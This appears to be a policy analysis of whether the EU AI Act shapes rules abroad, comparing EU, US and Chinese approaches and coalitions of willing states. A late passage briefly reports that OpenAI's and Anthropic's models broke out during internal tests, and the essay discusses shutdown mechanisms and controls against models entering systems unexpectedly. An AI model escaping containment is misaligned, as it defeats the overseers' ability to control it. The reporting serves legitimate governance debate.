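Regulatory capacity is the weakest of the five conditions, because the AI Office has few staff and most governments set up their own authorities late.

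Whether a company can make a separate version of its product for one market depends on which part of the product the rule covers. Developers train one very expensive model and serve it worldwide, so training a second one for Europe would rarely make sense. Safety tests are also hard to limit to one market, because the result of testing whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon holds in every country. Protection against theft covers the same model file wherever the customers live.

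But companies can vary what they add after training from country to country, including filters, labels, account settings and documents. In January 2026, after the scandal over sexual images made with Grok, xAI said it would block the chatbot from producing pictures of real people in underwear in countries where this is illegal.

Schwab and colleagues set out two opposing arguments about whether the EU's AI rules will spread through its market. The first comes from Christoph, who argues that the EU's privacy law spread because companies had to rebuild the systems that stored and processed their data, and keeping a weaker parallel system then made no economic sense. Under the AI Act, by contrast, a company can sell the same model everywhere and give the full documentation only to its European customers. Christoph makes an exception for the most advanced models, because the rules may eventually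 require changes to the models themselves. Iradukunda, however, argues that all the safety measures in the EU's Code of Practice apply to the model itself, so companies that sign the Code will follow them worldwide.

The two positions differ less than they seem to, because Christoph's exception covers most of what Iradukunda describes. But some safety measures don't change the model. For example, a company could switch off, for one region, a separate filter that blocks questions about nerve agents, although it would have little reason to do so.

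### What forecasters expected in 2022

In 2019 Ursula von der Leyen and Angela Merkel both called for a European AI law modelled on the GDPR. In 2022, while the AI Act was still a draft, Alex Engler predicted a "limited" effect in Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*. Two months later, *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) forecast that parts of the Act would spread through both companies and foreign laws.

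Siegmann and Anderljung expected the strongest effect among large American technology companies with high-risk systems, including medical devices, some software for managing workers, certain legal tools and some systems that sort people by their faces or bodies. Systems that judge creditworthiness seemed less likely to change, because those markets are more regional. Siegmann and Anderljung also explained that splitting a product becomes expensive when a rule affects an early design choice, because the developer has to fork the product at that point and maintain two versions of everything built on top.

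Nobody can yet check the main part of this forecast, because the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems. A side remark about foundation models has held up better. The 2021 draft had no separate rules for these models, but Siegmann and Anderljung thought their developers might adapt anyway, so that products built on the models would pass European tests. They added that the EU might write specific rules for them. The EU has since done so, and most of the visible effect so far concerns those rules.

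They were too optimistic about regulatory capacity, which they counted among the reasons to expect a Brussels effect.

### Who signed the Code of Practice

The Code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last is meant only for the few companies whose models carry systemic risk. Euronews reported 26 signatories on 1 August 2025, the day before the duties for general-purpose models began. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, now lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

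Meta refused to sign the Code, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Chinese developers such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot are not on the list of signatories either. Not signing doesn't exempt a company from the Act.

The signatures on the EU's code of practice show that most leading developers would rather cooperate with the EU than fight it or leave, but not that anyone outside Europe is better protected. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories expected less scrutiny and smaller fines, which are reasons to sign even for a company that plans to treat Europe separately from its other markets. The American government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

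### Changes in company documents

A company changing its general safety policy to match the Code would be better evidence of a worldwide effect. The Code asks developers of the most capable models to write a safety framework, which sets out the risks they test for and what they do when a model reaches a dangerous level. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published such frameworks by May 2024, more than a year before the Code appeared, so the EU largely wrote down what the leading companies already did.

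Google later made one change that fits the theory. The Code requires every signatory with such a model to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. In September 2025, two months after the Code came out, Google added harmful manipulation to the framework that covers its models worldwide. Google credited its own research on the subject, so the timing only suggests that the Code played a part. In April 2025, before the Code was final, OpenAI had removed persuasion from the risks it tracks.

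Since January 2026, a California law has also required large developers to publish their frameworks, so a company that rewrites its framework now may be responding to California's rules as much as the EU's.

Among companies in general, the Act's influence is real but small. *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (Hajdari, 2026) reports on a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of 2,973 companies worldwide. Only 13% had a formal framework for governing AI, and 53% of those cited the Act. Of the companies that cited it, 47% had their headquarters outside the EU, which comes to about 95 companies, or 3% of the sample.

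About a third of these companies are American, and information technology firms make up the largest group. Many presumably sell in Europe, so the Act applies to at least part of their business anyway. A company can also mention the Act without changing what it does. Across the whole sample, only 12.4% of companies had a policy requiring a person to review individual AI decisions.

*A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found "only faint traces" of the EU AI Act in AI developers' privacy documents. Only Mistral, a European company, referred to the Act explicitly, while developers everywhere still used GDPR vocabulary. This is weak evidence against a Brussels effect, because the Act's duties for models mostly concern safety, copyright and technical documentation, which companies don't usually discuss in a privacy policy.

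### Products that reached Europe late

Several companies have kept AI products out of Europe for a time:

- Google opened its chatbot Bard to 180 countries in May 2023 but did not offer it in the EU until July, after Ireland's privacy regulator had raised questions.
- Meta launched its AI assistant in the United States in September 2023 and in the EU in March 2025, with fewer functions.
- Apple brought its AI features to European iPhones in April 2025, about five months after the American launch, and blamed the Digital Markets Act.
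- Meta's licences for the versions of Llama 3.2 and Llama 4 that can process images do not let people or companies based in the EU use them directly.

Companies mostly blamed privacy or competition law for these delays, some of which began before the AI Act existed. *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion article in The Brussels Times, says some American firms reacted the same way to earlier digital laws, redesigning only their European services. The writer thinks the AI Act may have more effect outside Europe because its fines are higher and because running separate systems of AI governance could be too complex.

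The delays show that companies can leave Europe out for a while when a product is new and its legal position is unclear. In most cases they launched there within months, which suggests that the market was worth the cost of complying. Meta's Llama licences are the main exception, but Meta gave those models away, so it lost no sales in Europe.

### Countries that borrowed from the Act

Legislators abroad have borrowed the Act's ideas more often than its text. *Burying the Brussels Effect*, from the American think tank CEPA, found few close imitations. Some of the bills it discusses have since stalled or lapsed.

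| Country | What it took from the EU | Main difference | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Norway | The Act itself | None intended | Adopting it as a member of the EU's wider market |
| South Korea | Risk categories, transparency duties, a computing threshold | No bans, no compulsory outside checks before sale, fines of about €21,000 at most | In force since January 2026, with fines suspended for at least a year |
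| Peru | Risk-based rules | Weak oversight | Two laws passed |
| Brazil | Risk levels, including banned uses | Weaker high-risk rules after industry pressure | Passed by the Senate in 2024, still in the lower house |
| Canada | Duties for the riskiest systems | Details left to later regulations | Lapsed in January 2025 |

*Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (Caldero, 2026) reports that Brazil's bill was still before the Chamber of Deputies in November 2026. Privacy Laws & Business gives Chile's bill as another example of imitation, and Vietnam passed a law with risk categories in December 2025. Norway is a separate case because it follows EU market law under a treaty and has no vote on it.

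CEPA lists Britain, Japan, Singapore, Australia, New Zealand and Switzerland among the countries that chose lighter rules. Switzerland is adjusting its existing laws to fit the Council of Europe's convention. Schwab and colleagues found the same preference in the 20 jurisdictions they studied. Sixteen address at least three of the four subjects examined (risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting), but only 22% of the provisions are in binding law. Kenya and Nigeria, however, are drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers in the sample.

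South Korea's law is the best test of the *de jure* effect, since it is in force in a country with a large technology industry and close trade with Europe. Korean legislators started from the EU's AI Act and kept its vocabulary, but they left out most of what makes it expensive to comply with because they expected those parts to hurt Korean companies.

### What division did to the text

The explanations given for this selective borrowing have little to do with quarrels in the Council and would apply even to a united EU. CEPA cites the high cost of assessing a system before it goes on sale, the Act's complexity, and many governments' belief that AI will bring more benefits than risks. Critics quoted in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) warn that EU rules may not suit the economies, social norms and enforcement capacity of poorer countries.

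Division within the EU made the AI Act harder for other countries to copy. In *The EU AI Act in a Global Perspective*, Almada names two obstacles to its spread: the Act relies on institutions that only the EU has, and it embodies compromises specific to EU politics. Examples of such compromises are the governments' bargaining over police use of facial recognition and the 2026 deal on products. Under the amended Act, AI in toys falls under one law and AI in machinery under another. That split reflects an argument between Germany and other European governments, and a country such as Chile has no reason to copy it.

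Compromise can also make a law easier to borrow from, because foreign legislators who can't use all of it can still adopt parts. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) contrasts the hope of a global standard with a view of the EU AI Act as one approach among several that countries can learn from while trying their own. South Korea and Brazil fit that view better than they fit Bradford's original theory.

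### The 2026 postponement

The postponement came too late to explain most of the foreign choices. South Korea's parliament passed its lighter law in December 2024 and Canada's bill lapsed the following month, while the Commission was still insisting on the original dates.

Schwab and colleagues summarise Anton Leicht's view that the Act has faltered, with repeated delays and politically fragile enforcement against leading developers. He concludes that countries without such developers should give up trying to constrain them and instead regulate how people use AI. He also bases this advice on his view that no international agreement can bind the United States at present.

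Critics who find the Act too strict were not satisfied either. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and writes that Brussels has only gained time. South Korea has just begun to apply its own AI law, and Song (2026) made a similar argument to readers there on the news site Wikitree, writing that the dates had moved but the estimated compliance cost of €29,300 a year for each high-risk system remained a burden.

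A company outside Europe has no reason to adopt the high-risk rules worldwide before they apply in Europe, unless its European customers ask it to. By the end of 2027 it may also have built several more generations of its product without following the rules, which makes adapting later more expensive. In the invented example, a company that expects the rule to change again knows that complying today would cost 15 and that it can keep its European market for now by doing nothing.

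### Model rules and high-risk rules compared

| | General-purpose models | High-risk systems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Duties begin | August 2025, as planned | December 2027 and August 2028, each at least a year late |
| Main enforcer | AI Office | National authorities |
| Detailed guidance | Code published in July 2025 | Technical standards unfinished |
| Companies affected | Perhaps a few dozen, mostly large | Thousands, many of them small |

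The model rules have had more influence so far. Nearly all the leading American developers have accepted the Code at least in part, and they answer the AI Office's questions. Having a single enforcer probably helped.

However, the comparison can't isolate that factor. Independent experts drafted the Code in less than a year, while the committees writing the high-risk standards have to reconcile national standards bodies across dozens of kinds of products. The model rules also apply to something that is expensive to split into separate versions for different markets. Disagreement among governments explains little of the delay to the high-risk duties.

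France, Germany and Italy opposed the rules for AI models until almost the end of negotiations in 2023. Those rules still started on time, while the rules for high-risk systems, which were less contentious in the final talks, were delayed. How strongly states oppose a rule before its adoption is therefore a poor guide to how long it will last.

National authorities do much of the supervision of the rules on marking AI-generated content, but the main start date of 2 August 2026 held, apart from four extra months for systems already on sale. CADE Project's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* reports that about 190 organisations had signed the separate code for these rules by the end of July. That number is not comparable with the 21 full signatories of the Code for models, because organisations that use AI can also sign the transparency code. But it suggests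 that companies will prepare for a rule with many enforcers if they believe it will take effect on schedule. Siegmann and Anderljung saw a modest chance that such labels would spread beyond Europe, because a company that removed them elsewhere might look dishonest.

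## Are the United States and China more united, and do they gain from a bloc's divisions?

A country that rejects the EU's AI rules can look to the United States or China for a model. Many commentators expect one of the two to write the world's rules, because each has a single government that can decide while the EU is still negotiating. This will happen only if those governments are more united about AI than the EU is, and if other countries adopt American or Chinese rules when the EU is divided.

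### One voice in the standards bodies

Research on technical standards found that speaking with one voice helps, which supports part of the argument, but in product standards Europe had the single voice. *Standards for global markets* (Büthe and Mattli, 2010) examined the bodies that write international product standards. In The Regulatory Review's *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (2011), the two political scientists summarise their wider project, for which they surveyed more than 2,000 companies and conducted over 200 interviews. The project covered the board whose accounting rules apply in more than a hundred countries, as well as ISO and IEC, which write about 85% of international standards for manufactured goods.

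Büthe and Mattli argue that companies have more influence in international standards bodies when organisations at home tell them early about planned standards and bring them to a single position. They find that a state's economic power does not explain this influence. Europe's national standards bodies coordinate in common committees and generally stop national work on a subject once joint work begins, but each keeps its own vote in ISO. In the United States, hundreds of private organisations write product standards and often compete with one another.

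The positions were reversed in accounting, where the United States was more united than Europe. One American board writes the rules with the stock market regulator's backing, while European countries had different accounting traditions. Europeans therefore tended to get their way on product standards, and Americans on financial rules.

In AI, Europe's advantage has been smaller. In December 2023, a joint ISO and IEC committee, with a secretariat run by the American standards institute, published a standard for managing AI inside companies. European experts judged that such standards mostly address risks to the company rather than the public, so they set out to write their own. Until those are ready, companies that want a certificate can only get the international one. The delay has left room for an international standard that Europeans helped to write, so it is not an American or Chinese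 victory.

### When great powers disagree

The American political scientist Daniel Drezner puts much more weight on economic size. Drezner, in *The Persistent Power of the State in the Global Economy*, summarised his 2007 book *All Politics Is Global*, which argues that governments of very large markets write the rules that others follow. He counted two such powers, the United States and the EU. Agreement between them was, in his view, both necessary and sufficient for effective global rules. His book distinguishes four outcomes:

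| | Smaller countries mostly agree | Smaller countries object |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Great powers agree** | Common rules worldwide | The great powers write the rules in a small club |
| **Great powers disagree** | Rival sets of rules | Empty texts, which Drezner called "sham standards" |

Governments agree when the benefits of a common rule exceed the cost of changing their own. That cost is highest where powerful groups at home have invested in the existing rules and cannot easily move into another business. In a later contribution to the same exchange, Cato Unbound's *Thickening Global Government* (2007), Drezner expected no effective rules on problems that like-minded countries cannot solve by themselves. AI safety may be such a problem, since a dangerous model can do damage far from the country that built it.

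Ann Florini, a scholar then working in Singapore, replied that Drezner treated the interests of states as fixed and that China and India would have to become decision-makers too. She was right about China, and adding it makes agreement harder to reach. But nothing in Drezner's theory implies that one power wins because another's members quarrel. As long as the EU has a rule and a large market, the rule stays in force there. Division matters in this theory if it leaves the EU without a rule or unable to join an agreement that the others want.

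### Fifty states and one president

The United States has no general federal law on AI safety. Presidents can act quickly, but a later president can undo their work. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government, and President Trump cancelled the order 15 months later, on his first day in office.

Most binding American AI rules come from the states. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted about 100 AI measures adopted by 38 states in 2025. California's law on the safety frameworks of large developers is in force, and a similar New York law is due to take effect in January 2027. Colorado passed a law on high-risk AI in 2024 and then postponed it, much as the EU did.

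Companies dislike dealing with many state laws, and Washington has tried several times to override them.

| Date | Attempt | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May 2025 | The House passes a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws | The Senate removes it by 99 votes to 1 |
| December 2025 | Trump orders the Justice Department to sue states and threatens to withhold some broadband money | An order cannot repeal a state law, so the laws stand unless a court or Congress overrides them |
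| June 2026 | A Democrat and a Republican in the House draft a three-year override | Congress does not pass it before the November elections |

The 2026 draft by Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte would also have written existing federal AI programmes into law (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). A safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). By late September, a weak measure on electricity costs was the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the elections, according to News From The States (*‘Dumbfounds us all’*, 2026).

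Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and will control them from January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith and colleagues (2026) expect the patchwork of state AI laws to survive, but think a federal standard and closer ties to Europe are possible. The president can veto any bill, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) sees the likely veto as a reason for Congress to aim for light regulation.

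The EU sees an opportunity in the division between Trump and Congress. According to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarised in November, the EU is renewing its push for a global AI pact after failing to win Trump over, and von der Leyen said that working with Congress offered a chance to discuss the pact. Washington has used the same approach against the EU, whose governments it tends to lobby separately.

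### Six signatures at the White House

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page text with "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. Trump called it "morally binding". The text mentions future laws or regulations only vaguely.

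The Accord had no deadlines until the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. By 31 December each company is to have an internal safety team, an outside auditor and a published timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each must have minimum internal standards and will aim to have a committee of independent directors review its compliance. The technical controls should, among other things, keep models from entering computer systems "in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The promises remain voluntary, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

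The administration went from signature to deadlines in about two months, while the AI Act took three years to pass and longer to apply. But the Accord moved quickly partly because it leaves out issues that slowed the Europeans down, such as who can impose fines on whom. Microsoft and Amazon have not signed it. Meta has, although it refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice the year before.

Even people who welcomed the Accord disagreed about its purpose. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were now accepting responsibility for safety. Earlier in the year, the White House had been in open conflict with Anthropic, which refused to remove protections from its technology (The National, *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives*, 2026).

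The administration also has a voluntary framework for reviewing the most advanced models, which supports an executive order of 2 June 2026. In the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups asked Trump to publish the framework and objected to a confidential process that gives the government priority access to such models. Foreign governments could not copy the framework because it was unpublished.

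### Chinese ministries and provinces

China has more binding national rules on AI than the United States. Since 2022 its regulators have issued rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic images and sound, and chatbots and other generative AI offered to the public. Providers of public chatbots must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms, and since September 2025 companies have had to label AI-generated content. Many of these duties concern political control of information, which few democracies would want to adopt, but some resemble EU rules.

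Chinese ministries still disagree, though mostly out of public view. In April 2023 the internet regulator published draft rules requiring companies to guarantee the truth and accuracy of their training data. The final rules, which seven agencies issued that July, required only that companies take effective measures to improve the data, and exempted research and products not offered to the public. The agencies included the ministries responsible for industry and science, which want Chinese companies to catch up with American ones and probably pushed for the changes. Companies also lobbied, so the changes can't be credited to the ministries alone.

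China's government planned in 2023 to submit a general AI law, but the legislature's 2025 plan no longer listed one. China therefore has no single law like the EU's AI Act, only rules from agencies with different aims.

Chinese provinces and cities compete for AI companies with subsidies, cheap computing power and their own regulations. In 2022, Shenzhen and Shanghai each passed a regulation to promote the AI industry. In July 2025 Xi Jinping publicly asked whether every province needed to build up AI, computing centres and electric cars, which suggests that Beijing was having trouble restraining them. China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes, launched in February 2025, is a network of universities and research institutes rather than a single office.

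These disputes delay or soften Chinese rules, but they do not produce a publicly dissenting minority that foreigners can approach. Provinces cannot veto a national regulation, and a foreign government cannot offer Guangdong a trade deal in return for opposing Beijing. China is more united than the EU in dealing with outsiders, but perhaps not much more united in applying its rules at home.

### An organisation with 38 members

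China published its Global AI Governance Action Plan on 26 July 2025, a non-binding list of 13 points that supports the UN and existing standards bodies. The same day, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at a conference in Shanghai, as Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025* (2025) reported. A foreign ministry official said the organization would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China*.

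On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed WAICO's founding agreement, which places its headquarters in Shanghai. The Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation for AI cooperation and governance. The signatories included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries, according to Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body* (2026). Eight more countries joined within weeks. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists 37 members, none of them in the EU. India, South Korea and the G7 countries are not members either.

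China's legislature ratified the agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organisation on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Economic Daily's *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), a commentary in a state newspaper, presented the ratification, less than four months after the signing, as an answer to fragmented global governance. The contrast in speed is fair, since the Council of Europe's AI convention had no ratifications more than a year after it opened for signature. But it is easier for a state to ratify an agreement for an organisation that it designed and will host than to accept duties in someone else's treaty. None of the other founders had yet ratified. Yicai's *中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026) put their number at 38 and reported a foreign ministry spokesman as saying that work to get the organisation running was continuing.

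By the time of the signing, the organisation's priorities had moved away from writing rules. SESEC lists them as training and technical cooperation for developing countries, matching suppliers with customers, and support for the UN. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a body of communications authorities in former Soviet states, adds the harmonisation of technical standards. That work could matter in ISO, where every country has one vote, if members learn to vote together. But many members have few experts to send, and SESEC considers it an open question whether they will adopt Chinese-led standards.

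Joining the organization has not so far committed any member to Chinese rules. Brazil joined while its lower house was considering a bill with EU-style risk levels, and Vietnam joined after passing a law with risk categories. Serbia and Georgia are candidates for EU membership, which would require them to adopt the AI Act. Most members probably joined for help with technology. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, saying at the launch that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies".

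China's regional diplomacy also does not always bring in every partner. The AI declaration of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security and economic group, lists nine member states as its authors but not India, which is also a member, according to the text reproduced in Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*.

### Refusing to sign in Paris

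At an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries and organisations signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI. China, India and the EU signed, but the United States and Britain refused. Vice President J.D. Vance warned against excessive regulation and criticised the EU's digital laws. A year later, Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, described Vance's speech as an attempt to turn the conversation "from safety to opportunity". Britain gave a different reason for refusing, saying that the text lacked practical clarity about global governance and did not adequately address national security.

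European division cannot explain the refusals, because the EU and its governments had all signed. Britain, no longer a member, moved closer to the United States because it wanted good relations. Ministers reportedly postponed a planned AI bill that month to keep in step with the Trump administration, which is one of the clearer cases of a country taking an American approach.

The United States had more influence on the text at the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. It signed a declaration that stressed "industry-led voluntary measures". MeriTalk contrasts this emphasis with the focus on safety at Bletchley in 2023 and says it fits the administration's views. In September the G20, under an American presidency, issued *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), which is about productivity and growth.

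A country can comply with the New Delhi text by doing nothing, so in practice the American preference spreads as an absence of rules. The White House rejects "global governance" and offers other countries "real AI sovereignty" instead, according to its *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The administration does set rules for American technology abroad, deciding who may buy advanced chips and how buyers must protect them. But it mostly prevents international rules on how companies should test their models for dangerous abilities.

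Drezner's "sham standards" is a fair label for the summit declarations, except that their drafters never claimed to be writing binding rules.

### When Europe's divisions helped a rival

A divided Europe did lose ground in some older cases, and accounting is probably the best example. In the early 1990s European countries had no common accounting rules that American investors would accept. To list its shares in New York in 1993, the German carmaker Daimler-Benz had to report by American rules, which turned that year's profit into a large loss. Other companies followed, and in 1998 Germany let listed companies use American or international rules in place of its own for their group accounts. The EU responded in 2002 by requiring listed companies to use the international rules from 2005.

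European companies adopted American rules partly because Europe offered no alternative. They also wanted access to the world's largest stock market, so a common European rule might not have helped them unless the American regulator accepted it.

China gained from separate European decisions in 2015, when it was founding the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank. The United States urged its allies to stay out, but Britain announced on 12 March that it would join, and Germany, France and Italy followed within a week. Fourteen of the EU's 28 members became founders. They strengthened a Chinese-led institution, but they also helped write its rules, which resemble the World Bank's. No EU country has joined China's AI organisation.

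The United States has not always gained from Europe's divisions. When European governments failed to agree on a colour television system in 1965 and 1966, France chose its own, West Germany and Britain chose another, and none of the three adopted the American one. EU governments have quarrelled over genetically modified crops for decades and have usually been unable to assemble a qualified majority for or against a new product. American pressure still failed to change the EU's strict rules, and Drezner found that the rest of the world split between the European and American approaches.

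The nearest AI example of the EU losing a rule through division is the AI Liability Directive, a proposal to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. The 27 national liability laws continued to apply, and American liability law did not fill the gap. This suited companies that preferred no new duties and left victims in the same position.

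No country appears to have chosen American or Chinese AI rules because EU governments disagreed with one another. But governments rarely announce why they rejected another's rules, so these disagreements may have led some to reject the EU's.

### Chips, loans and laboratories

Several things explain American and Chinese influence better than European disunity does, starting with technology that other countries want. The United Arab Emirates needs American chips for its data centres. According to *US-UAE AI Acceleration Working Group deepens ironclad partnership*, G42, the country's leading AI company, has built what it calls a Regulated Technology Environment to meet security and governance requirements that the American and Emirati governments agreed. The UAE accepted American rules as a condition of buying the chips. Even a fully united EU, which buys American chips itself, could not have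 offered the same deal.

Washington is trying to extend this kind of influence. In February 2026 it announced a Tech Corps, financing and work on standards to spread American AI (Dallas Express, *U.S. Reveals Tech Corps, Financing, And Standards To Power Global AI Adoption*, 2026). It also leads Pax Silica, through which countries with advanced technology companies seek reliable supplies of chips, minerals and energy. China has long offered loans along with telecoms equipment, and SESEC compares China's AI organisation to the Belt and Road Initiative, its programme of infrastructure projects abroad.

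Countries that buy the equipment do not always accept the rules. Belgrade installed Huawei cameras that can recognise faces, but in 2021 and again in 2022 the Serbian government withdrew a draft law that would have allowed their use for live identification, after protests at home and criticism from Europe.

The location of the leading laboratories may matter more than exports or loans. All six signatories of the Accord are American, and people around the world use their products. If an auditor hired under the Accord finds a dangerous flaw and the company repairs the model, users in Kenya benefit even if Kenya has no such rule. But few governments outside the United States can detect poor auditing, though the EU's AI Office can order its own evaluation.

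## Can a smaller group of willing states do better than a whole bloc?

Governments that agree on AI safety can act without waiting for the rest of their bloc. In the autumn of 2026, two overlapping groups of governments issued joint texts on the most capable AI models, seven weeks apart. Both groups included some EU members but neither the United States nor China.

### The Call for Control

In September a researcher at Anthropic publicly warned about the speed of AI development, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, began contacting other leaders. He remarked that governments would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of their products, according to NTB's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026).

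On 21 September he and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published a short statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before release, and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They want UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, verify compliance and convene governments when a model's abilities cross a threshold.

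The Call would be hard for a signatory to break because it has no deadlines and mostly describes what companies and UN members should do. Still, its demand for compulsory testing goes beyond what governments asked for at Bletchley in 2023.

Leaders from 20 countries signed at launch, along with the president of the European Commission. Eight are in the EU: Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Ireland, Latvia, the Netherlands and Spain. These eight have about 38% of the EU's population, enough to block a law in the Council but far too little to pass one. By the next day, 21 countries had signed (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*).

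Norway has good reason to build small groups of willing states, because it follows EU market law without a vote on it. In March 2026 it agreed with Canada to explore joint work on frontier models designed for safety (Norwegian government, 2026). In November it agreed with Britain that their testing institutes would share methods, though the agreement creates no legal obligations (Cabinet Office, *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Norway will also make frontier AI safety its main theme when it chairs Nordic-Baltic digital cooperation in 2027 (Nordic Defence Sector, *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair*, 2026).

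### The Paris declaration

On 9 November President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 leaders, company chiefs and researchers, in Paris and by video. Nine governments and nine companies signed the resulting text, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The French presidency published the same text under the title *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026).

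| | Call for Control | Paris declaration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Governments | 20 at launch, eight of them in the EU, plus the Commission | Nine, three of them in the EU (Finland, France, the Netherlands) |
| Companies | None | Nine, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral |
| Testing | Mandatory before release, with independent evaluation | A common evaluation framework, with non-sensitive results published in a standard format |
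| Incidents | Shared reporting of serious incidents | Information sharing and early warning |
| Other duties | None | Shutdown mechanisms, protected channels for whistleblowers |
| New institution | UN members should explore one | Signatories will explore whether a "cooperation mechanism" would help |

The Paris signatories made promises about their own conduct, which the signatories of the Call mostly did not. But they qualified many of these promises. Developers promised to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". All signatories promised to ensure compliance with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, so a company has nothing to comply with where authorities have done neither. The signatories also set no shared limits on risk. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA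 said the text lacked teeth.

The promise to be able to shut models down is firmer, and it covers training and internal use. The AI Act may not cover internal tests like those in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke out, so the small group may have gone further than the bloc's law on this point. However, nobody can fine a company for breaking the promise.

### Reading the signature lists

Germany and the Commission signed the Call but not the Paris declaration. France, Britain and Japan signed in Paris but had not signed the Call by the day after its launch. These absences are poor evidence of opposition. The Paris text praises the Call, so France can hardly have objected to it in principle. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wanted to broker a global agreement during his country's coming G20 presidency, and he may have thought this would be easier if Britain had not already signed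 one side's text. Sweden had held a general election eight days before the Call came out.

The Commission's absence in Paris is harder to explain. The signatory list has a heading only for heads of state and government, which may have excluded it. The Commission was also investigating incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, and may not have wanted to sign beside companies it supervises. The German image-model developer Black Forest Labs signed, although the German government did not.

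The published lists differ. The day after the Paris meeting, Stanciuc counted six governments and ten companies. The Dutch government's list leaves out one of those companies, Japan's Sakana AI, and adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone.

### A board, a testing network and a pact

Canada signed both texts and also wants a permanent body. Its prime minister, Mark Carney, has spoken to other leaders about a "technology stability" board for AI (The Canadian Press, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*, 2026). The AI minister, Evan Solomon, discussed a safety organisation with his G7 counterparts on 22 September (Karadeglija, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, 2026). When journalists asked him the next day whether Canada was leading the effort, he talked about domestic policy. On 3 December Solomon said something had to be set up very quickly (Karadeglija,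 *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*, 2026). In November several research groups and two members of the European Parliament asked EU leaders to back the board, Uuk reported.

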